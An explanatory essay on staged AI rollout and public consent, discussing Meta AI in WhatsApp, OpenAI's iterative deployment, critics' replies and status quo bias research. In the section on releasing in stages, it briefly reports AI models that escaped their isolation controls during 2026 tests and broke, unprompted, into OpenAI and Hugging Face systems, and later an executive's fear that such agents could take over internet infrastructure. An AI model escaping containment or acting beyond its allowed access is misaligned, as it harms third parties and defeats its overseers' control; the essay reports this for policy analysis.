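# Gradual Rollout, Normalization and Public Consent to AI

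## What does it mean to get around public consent by small steps?

Staged rollout means introducing a system in steps that expand its users, its powers or the area where it operates. Companies decide to release many AI systems this way, without a prior vote, statute or licence. Critics say that each step makes the next seem ordinary, until public opinion can no longer act as a check. Defenders say that people find out what they think of a technology by living with it, and that small steps give them the chance to do so. Both accounts can fit the same events.

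Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, launched a chatbot called Meta AI in the United States in 2023. In April 2024 it extended the chatbot to 13 more countries and built it into the search bars of all four apps, according to its *Meet Your New Assistant* (2024). eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, noted that people there now searched for old WhatsApp messages through Meta AI, which was still in testing. Meta released the chatbot in 41 European countries in March 2025, and its *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025) called this "the first step". Meta (2025) then announced that from 16 December 2025, in most regions, it would use people's conversations with the chatbot to help select the posts and adverts they saw, though talk of health, religion or politics would not affect the adverts. It notified users some weeks ahead. In November 2026 a test version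 of WhatsApp began to offer separate, named conversations with Meta AI in the chat list, according to WABetaInfo's *WhatsApp is rolling out chats powered by Meta AI on Android* (2026).

When Europeans complained about WhatsApp's Meta AI chatbot, which they could not remove from the app, WhatsApp called it "entirely optional". WhatsApp said that other features of the app are permanent too (BBC, *WhatsApp defends 'optional' AI tool that cannot be turned off*). *Cómo quitar Meta AI de WhatsApp* (Medina, 2026) reports that in late November 2026 users still could not remove the chatbot or switch it off, though they could ignore it and delete what they had told it.

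Two public authorities stepped in, but neither decided whether a messaging app should have a chatbot that its users cannot remove. The Irish data protection authority stopped the European release of Meta AI in June 2024 because Meta wanted to train its AI on Europeans' data, according to ANSA's *Meta AI to be rolled out in Italy, EU* (2025). In June 2026, during an antitrust investigation, the European Commission ordered Meta to let rival companies' chatbots back onto WhatsApp, as Chan (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*. If that order survives Meta's appeal, WhatsApp will hold more chatbots than before.

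### Consent, endorsement, acquiescence and acceptance

Public consent is a decision by the public or its representatives to allow something while they can still refuse it. A user who taps through a notice may agree for herself, but not for anyone else. The philosopher Moti Mizrahi pointed out in The Hill's *Don't let tech companies use us as guinea pigs* that medicine has both kinds of agreement, since volunteers consent to take part in a drug trial and the drug then needs approval before general sale. Meta AI had no equivalent of that approval.

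The condition about refusal matters because refusing can come too late. When Meta began training its AI on Europeans' public posts in 2025, the Hamburg data protection authority (2025) warned that a later objection would apply only to future training, since nobody can yet remove the influence of particular data from a finished model. Philosophers disagree about whether agreeing afterwards can ever make up for a decision people never made.

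The other three words describe states of mind or conduct, none of which requires a decision. Endorsement is judging that a thing is good or right to have. Acquiescence is putting up with a thing one does not endorse, often because resisting seems useless or too burdensome. Acceptance is the absence of active opposition, so it covers both. Suppose one WhatsApp user enjoys asking the chatbot for recipes, while another finds it a nuisance but stays because her whole family is on WhatsApp. Both accept the chatbot, but only the first endorses it, and a company that counts accounts or complaints cannot tell them apart.

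Counting how many people use AI is not a much better way to measure consent. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation. Forty-nine percent used chatbots (14% used Meta AI) and 63% thought AI was advancing too quickly, so at least 12% used chatbots and also thought AI was advancing too quickly. Use can also be barely voluntary. Sixty percent said they read the AI summaries that search engines now place above their results, and another 10% were not sure whether they did.

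People can also endorse a service without wanting to use it. Mathur, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Public Perceptions and Acceptance of Socially Intelligent AI Agents*, asked 200 US adults about imagined services, such as a robot that raises the alarm when an elderly parent falls. Participants were far more likely to be glad that a service existed for others than to seek it out themselves. Researchers who want to measure endorsement therefore have to ask about it directly. *Why (not) use AI?* (2025) did this by asking separately whether a technology should be developed and whether the respondent would ever use it.

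The clearest evidence of acquiescence comes from the workplace. Most of the visual artists surveyed in *How Professional Visual Artists are Negotiating Generative AI in the Workplace* (2026) strongly disliked generative AI and chose not to use it. Those who had used it often did so because they felt pressure from an employer or client, but adoption statistics would still include them as users.

A poll commissioned by the Austrian privacy group noyb (2025) found a similar pattern among 1,000 German users of Meta's apps. Only 7% wanted their data used for AI training. Another 66% opposed it, according to MLex's *Meta’s AI training opposed by two-thirds of German users, Noyb survey says* (2025), yet they were still users. Some may have formally objected, which makes them opponents, but the rest were acquiescing. noyb campaigns against Meta's data practices, so the exact figures deserve some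 caution, but the wording would have to be very slanted to create a 59-point gap where none existed.

### The claim in four links

The charge that small steps get around public consent sounds like a single claim. It is really a chain of four, and each can be tested separately:

1. Deployment begins without public authorisation.
2. The presence of the system changes attitudes, making people more favourable to it or less opposed.
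3. That change is normalization and not learning.
4. Later opinion no longer stops or alters the deployment.

The lack of authorisation is the easiest part of the critics' case to establish, but it matters least. Meta AI was introduced without authorisation, but so were nearly all consumer products, including WhatsApp's other permanent features, and few people think their arrival harmed democracy. The critics' case depends on what happens after the introduction.

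Normalization happens when people come to see a practice as ordinary because it is present, whatever its merits. Learning happens when new evidence about how a thing works or what it does changes their attitude. Suppose a WhatsApp user resented the chatbot in 2025 and no longer minds it. She may have learned something, for example if she worried that it read her private messages and then found out that it sees only what people send to it or mention it in. If she found out nothing and just stopped noticing the blue circle, her change of attitude is normalization. A pollster who asked her only whether she minds the chatbot would record the same answer in both cases. Learning can also make people more hostile, as it might if she discovered that her conversations now affected her adverts.

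The claim fails if any of its four links fails. If a parliament had voted to allow the chatbot, the small steps would not have got around public consent. If attitudes changed because people learned how the chatbot worked, a later majority in favour is an informed judgement, and critics have no more reason to discount it than any other majority. If opposition can still force a withdrawal or a redesign, the public still has a check, though a late one. A reader who thinks each link is 80% likely, given the ones before it, should put the whole chain at about 41%.

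The claim also fails if the system's presence leaves attitudes unchanged or hardens opposition. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) surveyed people in Switzerland before and after generative AI became widespread, and found that the share who considered AI "not acceptable at all" rose from 23.87% to 30.09%. The survey asked about uses such as hiring and the release of prisoners, which are very different from a chatbot in a messaging app, so the result does not settle the Meta case. But it is a reason not to assume that exposure increases approval.

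Public opinion can lose its force without anyone changing their mind, because people who dislike a system may decide that objecting is pointless and stop. Digital resignation is the form this takes with personal data, where people give up on controlling their data but still dislike its use. There are signs of something similar for AI generally. Pew Research Center's *AI in Americans' lives* reports that most Americans feel they have little or no say in whether AI enters their lives, and that about six in ten would like more control. People who had come to see AI as ordinary would have less reason to want that. Resignation is also a failure of public influence, and arguably a bleaker one, but small steps need not have caused it, since a single large step that nobody could reverse might have had the same effect.

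### Effects that nobody planned

None of the four links includes a motive. A rollout can weaken the public's ability to refuse without anyone intending that, although "getting around" consent suggests deliberate evasion, and some critics do mean that.

Competition is enough to explain many cases in which small steps get around public consent. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that fear of falling behind sets the pace of adoption. It draws on the examples of steam boilers and social media, where it says the burden fell on "those with little say in the decision". On this account, the public can lose its say because companies want to be early, even if none of them wants a powerless public.

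*Imposing AI* (Beignon, Thibault and Maudet, 2025) collects 90 examples of new AI features in 53 existing apps and programs, including the WhatsApp search bar. Some features were switched on by default. Some could be declined only with a button reading "maybe later", so users could not refuse outright. Because much of this software runs on the company's servers, the company can change it for every user overnight. The researchers think these designs impose AI on people, but they explicitly do not argue that the harm is deliberate. They looked for such designs in software that they and their contacts used, so the collection shows that these designs exist but cannot show how common they are.

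A prominent button is reasonable evidence that a company wants people to press it. Showing that the company planned to wear down public opposition takes much stronger evidence, such as internal documents that discuss the opposition. But a company with innocent motives can still damage consent, because consent depends on whether people could still refuse and whether their refusal changed anything.

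### The rival reading

People often cannot judge a technology before they have encountered it, and defenders of staged rollout give this as one of their reasons. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has said that people should start using AI agents early so that they have some sense of the world that more capable agents will bring. Mizrahi quoted the remark in The Hill to attack it.

To get opinions about unfamiliar services, Mathur and colleagues had to supply definitions and pictures, and they told participants to assume that each machine would perform at least as well as an average human. This was sensible for a study, but a referendum on chatbots in 2021 would have needed similar assumptions, and voters would have been judging those assumptions. By 2026, Gottfried and colleagues could ask US adults about their experience, and 30% said that using chatbots helped their productivity while 5%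 said it hurt. Requiring a decision in advance is not neutral either, because status quo bias, the preference for an option because it is the existing one, can favour refusal before a release as easily as acceptance after it.

This argument justifies a trial that people can end. It gives little support to a feature that users cannot remove, or to training that no objection can reverse. Gradual steps raise a further problem, because what people learned at one stage may not hold at the next. A user who decided in 2024 that Meta AI was harmless had judged a chatbot whose conversations did not yet help to choose her adverts. Much of the disagreement is about whether people can still refuse after they have learned about a product. The defenders' argument requires that they can, and critics complain that by then they usually cannot.

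Evidence could help distinguish learning from normalization. If people are learning, their acceptance should rise or fall as they find out how well a system works. If normalization is at work, acceptance should grow with time however well the system works, even among people who know no more about it than they did at the start. Meta's schedule would have allowed a comparison, since Australians got its chatbot in April 2024 and people in the European Union got it in March 2025. If Australians had become more accepting over those eleven months without knowing any more about the chatbot than Europeans did, that would have been evidence of normalization.

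An even better method is to follow the same people over time and ask for their reasons. *Tracing Generative AI in Digital Art* (2025) did this with Chinese painters, who resisted AI in 2021 and 2022, then adopted it pragmatically, and began to reconsider in 2025. Habituation alone would not predict that reconsideration. But painters have their livelihoods at stake, so they don't represent the public well, and some of the "pragmatic" adoption may have been acquiescence.

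Outcomes show whether public opinion still has force. The BBC noted that Microsoft let people disable Recall, an always-on feature, after a backlash, so late opposition can change a product. WhatsApp kept its chatbot, which fits the critics' claim but fits equally well with a public that was briefly and mildly annoyed and busy with other things. To tell which explanation is right, one would need to know how many people objected at the start, how strongly they felt, and whether those who went quiet had changed their minds or had just stopped expecting an answer.

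## Why do AI developers release in stages, and what do critics answer?

OpenAI has defended staged rollout at greater length than any other AI developer. It calls its version iterative deployment, which means releasing successive models to the public and learning from how people use them. Critics accept much of the argument, but they mostly dispute who does the learning and whether anyone outside the company can act on what is learned.

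### From GPT-2 to Mythos

OpenAI released a model in stages before it had a general policy of doing so. In February 2019 it announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a piece of text in fairly convincing prose, but held back the full version because it feared people would use it to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

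Anyone could download GPT-2 and keep it. In 2020, OpenAI kept GPT-3 on its own computers, and approved developers sent it text over the internet and got text back. This let OpenAI watch how people used the model, cut off customers, change the model after release, and charge for access. In November 2022, OpenAI released ChatGPT as a "research preview", which gave much the same kind of access to anyone who signed up.

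Some releases in 2026 were narrower. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding weaknesses in software, and soon faced complaints from people who wanted it. French president Emmanuel Macron called for wider access, arguing that Europe needed such tools to protect its infrastructure, according to Al Majalla's *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*. OpenAI took a middle position in its cybersecurity action plan, rejecting both unrestricted release of such capabilities and limiting them to a few chosen organisations.

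GPT-2's stages were increasingly large versions of a model that already existed, so a person who objected in February 2019 knew what was coming in November. Now, under iterative deployment, each stage is a new and more powerful model, and at the first stage even the developer doesn't know what the fifth will be able to do. People who accepted ChatGPT in 2022 were therefore not agreeing to the systems of 2026, which no one could have described at the time.

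### Faults that tests miss

OpenAI gave its reasons for releasing in stages in *Planning for AGI and Beyond* (2023). It uses AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. The company argued that developers learn things from real use that they cannot learn from planning, and that releasing a series of weaker systems first avoids having only one chance to get a powerful one right. It also argued that a gradual transition gives institutions time to adapt and regulate, and people time to work out what they want. Two years later, OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* described iterative deployment as a principle the company had adopted. Some of OpenAI's arguments for gradual release are much better supported than others.

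The claim about real use is the best supported. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained to work on a task for long periods without supervision. During limited use inside OpenAI, the model failed in new ways that existing tests had not caught. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of the model's actions, and then restored limited access. The company concluded that the experience reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

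It does show that developers can learn things from a system's use that they don't learn from tests. But the use was internal, so it is weak evidence that the users have to be members of the public. OpenAI could fairly answer that its staff don't represent the public well, and that a few hundred engineers will not reveal what happens when a lonely teenager talks to a chatbot every night.

That answer is correct, but it also worries critics, because it means some harms will first appear among the public. *The story of AI might be this* (Miller, 2026) begins with Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who had been talking to a chatbot on the companion service Character.AI for ten months when he died by suicide in 2024. Miller, who directs PauseAI UK, a group that campaigns to halt development of the most powerful systems, wants people to find and deal with dangers before they cause harm. No developer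 can do that for every danger, so the practical question is how much a company must learn from volunteers and staff before it releases a system to everyone else.

A further objection is that the feedback reaches the company and not the public. A ChatGPT user sees only her own conversations, while OpenAI can look for patterns across hundreds of millions of them. Citizens would need those patterns to judge whether the product is doing harm. OpenAI replies that it shares what it finds, and its 2025 statement listed published safety research, testing tools for other researchers and a commitment to "work in public". The report on the long-running model is a good example, since outsiders would otherwise know nothing about those failures. But OpenAI chose what went into the report, and readers cannot check what it left out. In 2023 OpenAI itself said it was important that efforts like its own submit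 to independent audits before releasing new systems.

### One chance to get it right

The case for releasing AI in stages rests on the view that AI develops continuously. On this view, each system is somewhat more useful than the last, and developers make the next one safe by learning from the current one. OpenAI said in 2025 that it now holds this view, on which "deployment aids rather than opposes safety". It said it used to hold a discontinuous view, on which AI leaps from toy problems to changing the world, and the only way to prepare is to treat today's weak systems with more caution than they seem to need.

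OpenAI gave its caution over GPT-2 as an example of the older way of thinking. Miles Brundage, who had worked on that release and later led policy research at the company, objected publicly in March 2025 that OpenAI was rewriting history. He pointed out that OpenAI had released GPT-2 in increments and shared lessons at each one, which is what iterative deployment means, and that this approach was not based on a belief in a sudden leap. He also asked what showed that the caution had been excessive given what people knew in 2019, rather than what they learned afterwards.

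Brundage is right about the history, at least on the sequence of events, and OpenAI seems to have partly accepted his point. When the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the passage in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, it described caution "disproportionate" to the systems' apparent power and a time "when we didn't release the model". OpenAI has since changed "disproportionate" to "outsized" and now writes that it "initially" didn't release the model. The revised passage still presents GPT-2 as an example of the discontinuous view.

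Brundage's larger worry in the dispute over a 2019 text generator was about the burden of proof. If a company remembers its past caution as a mistake because nothing went wrong, every uneventful release becomes a reason to be less careful with the next. Uneventful releases are weaker evidence of safety than they seem. If each release carried a 10% chance of a serious accident, five in a row would still pass without one 59% of the time. Becoming less careful in this way would also be normalization, but among the people who build the systems, and it could happen without any change in public opinion.

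Another weakness of the continuous picture is that a developer can release in small steps while its models improve in large ones. OpenAI conceded something close to this in 2025 when it wrote that insights from earlier models are "useful but not definitive" for future ones. Accidents may also happen before a release. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that during internal cybersecurity tests in 2026, models running with reduced safeguards got past the controls meant to isolate them. They broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and, without being told to, into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers.

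Release policy cannot address this kind of incident. MacCarthy and Beier (2026), in *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, stress that the models in that summer's incidents had not been released, and that the failure lay in how companies developed and tested them. Toh (2026), in *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, likewise asks for safeguards on risky uses of advanced models "behind closed doors". OpenAI has moved in this direction. Its 2026 newsletter *Pacing our model development* said the company was applying safeguards earlier in training and in more of its internal testing, not only in the run-up to a public release.

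### Time to adapt

OpenAI's 2023 statement says that a gradual transition gives people time to understand what is happening, adapt the economy and put regulation in place. By 2026 the company had developed this into a case for resilience, meaning a society's capacity to withstand and recover from disruption by AI. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argue in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that the future is safer if power is widely spread, so that more of the world can help build that resilience. They compare AI to the car, which they say became broadly beneficial because societies introduced seat belts, licences, traffic laws and crash tests, and they write that the goal "wasn't to stop people from driving".

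The car is an awkward example because society learned to live with it slowly, and many people died in the meantime. The United States did not require seat belts in new cars until 1968, sixty years after the Model T, and by then around 50,000 Americans a year were dying on the roads. OpenAI's own head of global affairs has drawn nearly the opposite lesson from the history of technology. In *To get AI right, it should be a right*, Chris Lehane (2025) complained that people considered the social effects of earlier technologies "long after they were widely adopted", and thought AI offered a chance to do better. Similarly, OpenAI's *Intelligence as a Utility* argues for protecting children before AI becomes fully embedded in everyday life.

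The two positions are compatible if society can build the protections while people are still adopting the product. Lehane wants access to AI treated as a right, and thinks societies will make these choices through wide participation. Much then depends on speed, because participation helps only if there is time to respond to what people learn from it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, have a separate reason to expect that society will have enough time to adjust. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish progress in AI methods from the spread of AI through the economy, which they argue is slow. Organisations have to redesign work around a new tool, and they do this most cautiously where errors can kill. Factories took decades to get the full benefit of electricity because they had to be rebuilt around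 it. Narayanan and Kapoor reject "fast takeoff", the idea that AI will suddenly race far ahead of human control, and they expect institutions to adjust as they have before.

On this account, the time comes from friction in society, and developers deserve no credit for it. Even if a company released everything tomorrow, hospitals would still take years to change. The argument is strong for hospitals, courts and banks but weak for consumer software, which meets hardly any friction. Meta, for example, put its chatbot into WhatsApp's search bar without any user having to reorganise anything.

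In security, friction that slows the diffusion of AI can also do harm, because it leaves defenders less time to protect themselves. An attacker with a capable model needs no committee's approval to use it, while a small hospital may take years to improve its defences. OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* sets out a plan to spend significant resources on securing organisations that will struggle to deploy defences as quickly as they need to.

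AI has not spread slowly everywhere. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, observed in June 2026 that four years earlier AI could barely write a sensible line of code, and that it now wrote most of the code at the leading developers. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei likened political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. AI companies are not typical employers, so their habits are weak evidence about the rest of the economy. But they also build the next models, so if they adopt AI quickly, the interval between steps can shrink even while everyone else adapts at the old speed.

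Releases may themselves shorten the interval. In 2023 OpenAI listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the possible downsides of deployment. Google had already provided an example. It had kept its conversational models from the general public, but announced a chatbot called Bard about ten weeks after ChatGPT appeared. Before releasing GPT-4 that year, OpenAI asked forecasters what would limit this effect. They predicted that waiting another six months and publicising the release more quietly would both help, according to the system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model.

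The usual reply is that if one company doesn't release, another will. Anthropic's experience supports this, since it trained the first version of its chatbot Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research, and the race began that November anyway. But the reply also weakens OpenAI's case for gradual release. If rivals set the pace, a single company achieves little by releasing in small, careful steps, just as it achieves little by holding back.

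A race between developers can shorten the early notice that staged release gives the public without eliminating it. Suppose a company working in secret would finish a very powerful system in 2034, but instead releases weaker versions from 2028. If the system still arrives in 2034, the public gets six years' warning. If the releases attract so much money and competition that it arrives in 2031, the public gets three. That is still better than no warning, so the race objection does not defeat OpenAI's claim. But anyone who needed the time before the system arrived, such as researchers trying to make it safe, loses three years.

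### Deciding while the stakes are low

OpenAI's last claim bears most directly on consent. OpenAI wrote in 2023 that a gradual transition lets people work out collectively what they want "while the stakes are relatively low". People can do this only if they know enough about a technology to judge it before it becomes hard to reject.

Those conditions tend not to hold at the same time. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge argued that people cannot foresee a technology's effects while it is easy to change, and that by the time they can see the effects, changing it has become expensive. In 2019 few people had any experience of language models, and refusing them would have disrupted very little. By 2026 OpenAI had more than a billion users and over 2 million business customers, according to its newsletter about its training pause. Many people now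 had experience of the models, but refusing them would have disrupted a great many lives and firms. There may have been a good moment in between, but nobody had the job of identifying it.

The 2023 statement also limits what people could decide. OpenAI wrote that it did not think it "possible or desirable for society to stop its development forever". It wanted society to agree on "extremely wide bounds" for the use of AI, with individual users choosing freely inside them. A public that may choose the bounds but may not stop development has some influence over the result, but it is not consenting to the whole. OpenAI was stating an opinion, though, and had no power to prevent legislatures from deciding otherwise.

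In 2025 OpenAI pointed to two efforts to help people make decisions collectively: a grant programme on democratic ways of deciding how AI models behave, and its Model Spec, a published description of how its models should act, on which it invites comment. Both deal with how a model should behave once it is released, not whether it should be released. The 2023 statement called for "public consultation for major decisions", and it is hard to think of a more major decision for an AI company than releasing a much more powerful model.

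If a developer's unreleased internal systems are well ahead of its products, people who use the products are forming opinions about the previous generation. The stakes can look low to a ChatGPT user when they are already high inside the laboratory, as happened during the Hugging Face incident. Holding a model back makes this problem worse, even when it is the responsible thing to do. Restricting Mythos kept a dangerous tool from criminals but also prevented voters from learning what such a tool is like.

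In 2023 OpenAI said that it would significantly change its plans for continuous deployment if the balance of benefits and risks shifted, but the company itself decides when that has happened. In 2025 it named some alternatives, including limiting a model to trusted users and releasing the AI's outputs instead of the AI itself. OpenAI has reportedly acted on this policy at least once. Moveable Feed's newsletter *The AI Pause That Should Change the Question* (2026) reports second-hand that OpenAI dropped the planned release of a new model in September after its own researchers raised safety concerns.

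### How gradual release compares with the alternatives

Gradual release can look worse than an ideal democratic decision but better than what might actually replace it. The table compares it with three alternatives.

| Path | What the public can know before the system arrives | What the public can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual release | How earlier and weaker versions behaved | The next step, if some body has the power to block it |
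| Sudden release | What the developer chooses to announce | Further use, once the whole system is in place |
| Secret development | Nothing, short of a leak or an accident | Nothing |
| Approval before release | What testers find and the approving body publishes | The release itself, through that body |

Sudden release and secret development are both clearly worse for consent than gradual release, and OpenAI has a good argument against them. A critic who thinks ChatGPT arrived too fast should not wish that OpenAI had instead spent ten years building something far stronger in private.

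Approval before release is a stronger alternative to staged release. It is the only option that includes a way to refuse. OpenAI's objection to planning "in a vacuum" still applies, since an approving body would be judging a product that hardly anyone had used. Medicine deals with this by combining approval with stages. A new drug goes to a few dozen volunteers, then to hundreds, then often to thousands, and at each point somebody outside the company can stop it. OpenAI's four claims are arguments for releasing AI in steps, and none of them counts against requiring a regulator to agree to each step.

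Defenders of staged release are right that requiring approval has drawbacks. Approval takes time, and a regulator can come under the influence of the companies it oversees or approve a fifth version simply because it approved the fourth. A rule that covers only release would also lengthen the period when only a company's staff can use its strongest model, which is the period that worries MacCarthy and Beier. Any approval scheme would therefore have to cover development too. OpenAI has moved partway towards this and now supports public institutions that evaluate models before deployment, but evaluation without the power to block a release would inform people without letting them refuse a model.

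### Did anyone intend to soften public opinion?

Some critics suspect that developers release in stages to wear down opposition. OpenAI's published documents do not show this. They come closest when they discuss adaptation. In 2023 the company wanted society and AI to "co-evolve", and in 2025 it wanted to "give society time to adapt". Those phrases could be read as a plan to get people used to AI so that they stop objecting, but in context OpenAI was writing about economies, regulation and safety research. It also expected people to experience "the benefits and downsides" for themselves, which fits poorly with an aim of wearing down their opposition.

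OpenAI openly tries to influence what people think of AI through public relations and political advocacy. In a newsletter issue listed in *The Prompt* (2025), it told readers that people feel better about "AI" than about "artificial intelligence". In April 2026, after industry leaders had suffered personal attacks, Lehane said that AI companies needed to do "a much better job" of talking about the technology (Angelo, 2026, *OpenAI policy chief says AI companies 'need to do a much better job'*). He has also published advice to candidates in the 2026 US midterm elections on what to say about AI, and says that a growing number had asked him for it (Lehane, *How to Win as an AI Populist*). These efforts show that the company cares about public opinion, but they don't show whether opinion has ever influenced the timing of a release.

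A company that planned to wear down public objections would be unlikely to publish the plan, so its absence from these documents does not rule it out. But commercial incentives are a simpler explanation for the same behaviour. In the newsletter on its training pause, OpenAI described a "reinforcing flywheel", in which broad access brings scale, scale supports new business, and the revenue pays for the computing power behind the next model. A company with that business model would release early and often even if the public had no objections.

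### Who sets the pace?

In 2026 developers themselves began to say the steps were coming too fast. In June, Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind warned G7 leaders that companies could not govern these systems alone, according to Capacity's *Tech titans caution G7* (2026). In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They wrote that society "may need the option to buy time" and that the world lacked the means to do so. Anthropic backed the statement and spoke of giving society time to prepare, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

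On 12 September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), writing that two things had changed his mind. First, AI was now helping to build its successors, which had made progress drastically faster since about the summer. Second, in the Hugging Face incident, a group of AI agents had pursued a goal with something like fanaticism. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over much of the internet's infrastructure.

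Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators lasting, employee-like access so they could check both how it trains its models and the finished product. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with help from governments where competition law stands in the way. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones. Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. Amodei insisted that pacing does not mean halting training.

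Amodei's essay uses part of the reasoning behind iterative deployment to reach a different conclusion. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too simple to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. Studying them for that purpose would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argues that there are now models worth studying, but not enough time to study them. OpenAI had said that developers learn by taking the next step, and Amodei adds that they also need to stop long enough to learn from the last one.

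He adds that society "must have a say" in how people use the technology, and that slowing down would allow time for public deliberation. His three steps involve ordinary citizens only through their governments. That could still amount to public consent if a legislature decided the limits, but it would amount to much less if governments only approved limits the companies had already agreed among themselves.

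Rival developers quickly agreed with Dario Amodei. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX develops the Grok models, wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, Altman agreed at half past twelve, and Hassabis called the direction correct that evening. Altman also said that OpenAI would let in evaluators and need not wait for legislation, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). The ABC report also listed obstacles, including commercial competition, rivalry with China and resistance from President Donald Trump. Amodei accepted that US companies could slow down only as much as their lead over China allowed.

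David Sacks, a technology investor and former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily. He said that if they didn't, everyone would know the agreement was a bid for "regulatory capture", meaning rules that favour the companies they are supposed to restrain. OpenAI has slowed down to some extent. It reported in a newsletter that it had paused one type of training for its upcoming models for two weeks, and that its largest planned run of that training remained on hold. The pause did not cover products, so customers would not have noticed it. The same newsletter announced that adverts in ChatGPT would reach 31 more European markets the following week. Slowing the development of frontier models is a different policy from slowing the release of products. Amodei's plan concerns development, and would not have removed Meta's chatbot from WhatsApp.

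Dave Karpf, a critic who has spent years analyzing technology executives' manifestos, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to him being in charge. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he notes that Anthropic was winning the race it proposed to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He thinks every part of the plan benefits Anthropic, and that the company could revise any part that hindered it.

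Karpf's best argument is about the evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Karpf replies that banks accept supervisors because governments require it and can impose heavy fines, and that an evaluator invited by a company is in a weaker position. If the AI industry pays her as well as its own engineers, she depends on it, and if she earns a fifth as much, she will eventually apply for a job there. He compares the likely result to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before the energy company collapsed in fraud.

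The evaluators could still be useful. They might well have caught some of that summer's failures, and an outsider working inside a company will learn more than one who waits for its report. But Amodei's comparison with banking works only if the company can't make the evaluators leave, and only a government can guarantee that. Karpf would start with existing powers. He cites Lina Khan, a former head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who argues that the commission could do far more to hold AI companies liable for the harm their products cause.

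## Why would people come to accept what has already arrived?

Critics of staged rollout assume that people become more willing to accept a system once it is in place. Psychologists and economists have looked for effects like this since at least the 1980s, mostly by asking students and paid volunteers to make hypothetical decisions. They have found several, of which the best established is real but fairly modest. Some of the more striking ones have replicated poorly or rest on very few studies.

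### Sticking with the current option

Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988), in *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, gave 486 students, most of them in the first year of a business degree, a questionnaire about decisions with two to four options each. Each student saw only one version of a question, which either presented the options on an equal footing or presented one of them as the existing arrangement. In one question, students had to choose how to invest an inheritance. The inheritance was cash in one version, and in the other it was a portfolio already largely in one of the investments, which they could change at almost no cost.

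Students chose most options more often when they were the status quo. The researchers summed up the pattern in two equations, where N is the share of people who choose an option when all are on an equal footing:

- share choosing it when it is the status quo = 0.17 + 0.83N
- share choosing it when another option is the status quo = 0.83N

If two options would split a neutral group evenly, about 59% of people choose whichever one is already in place. Unpopular options gain the most. An option that 10% of people would otherwise choose is chosen by about 25% when it is the status quo, while one that 80% would choose rises to about 83%.

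By the same equations, this bias alone could decide a close vote but could not make a widely disliked practice popular. Against a single rival, an option needs roughly 40% support in a neutral comparison before incumbency gives it a majority. The equations would raise the 7% support for Meta's AI training in noyb's German poll to about 23%. Applying equations from student questionnaires to Facebook users is a stretch, and Samuelson and Zeckhauser offered their own election example only as a metaphor, but the estimate gives a sense of scale.

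The finding has mostly held up. Xiao, Piara and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the status quo bias*, repeated four of the questions with two groups of Americans recruited online, one of 311 people and one of 316. They estimated that the original tests had, on average, only a 57% chance of detecting effects of the size reported. The bias reappeared when participants divided a road safety budget, chose an investment or chose a job, but largely not when they chose the colour of a new car.

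The budget question, the only one of the four about public policy, produced the strongest effect. The odds that participants chose a given budget were at least about two and a half times as high when it was the current one as when it was an alternative. Xiao and colleagues suggest that people may have assumed many others had already scrutinised a public budget, whereas most people know which colours they like without help. They could not test this explanation. If it is right, the bias should be strongest among people with no firm opinion, which describes most people when a technology is new, and much weaker among those who already hate it.

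Real decisions show a similar pattern. Harvard employees could change health plans every year, but in most years fewer than 4% did. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found that 33% of employees aged 32 to 41 who had enrolled before 1980 had the long-standing Blue Cross plan, compared with 12.4% of recent arrivals in the same age group.

The one exception came when Blue Cross introduced a version of its plan with lower premiums that left patients to pay more of their own bills. Within a year, 466 people, about 5% of everyone enrolled, moved to it from the standard plan. Many Blue Cross members who had ignored unfamiliar kinds of plan accepted a variation on the one they had. This is the closest thing in the data to the small step that worries critics of AI rollouts. But the members chose the new plan and it saved them money, so this doesn't prove that small steps get people to accept things against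 their interests.

### Do people value what they have, or just not bother to change it?

Loss aversion, the tendency to give a loss more weight than a gain of the same size, is the usual explanation for status quo bias. Someone who compares a change with her present situation sees both losses and gains, and the losses count for more. In experiments, people who had just received a coffee mug typically wanted about twice as much to sell it as others would pay to buy one.

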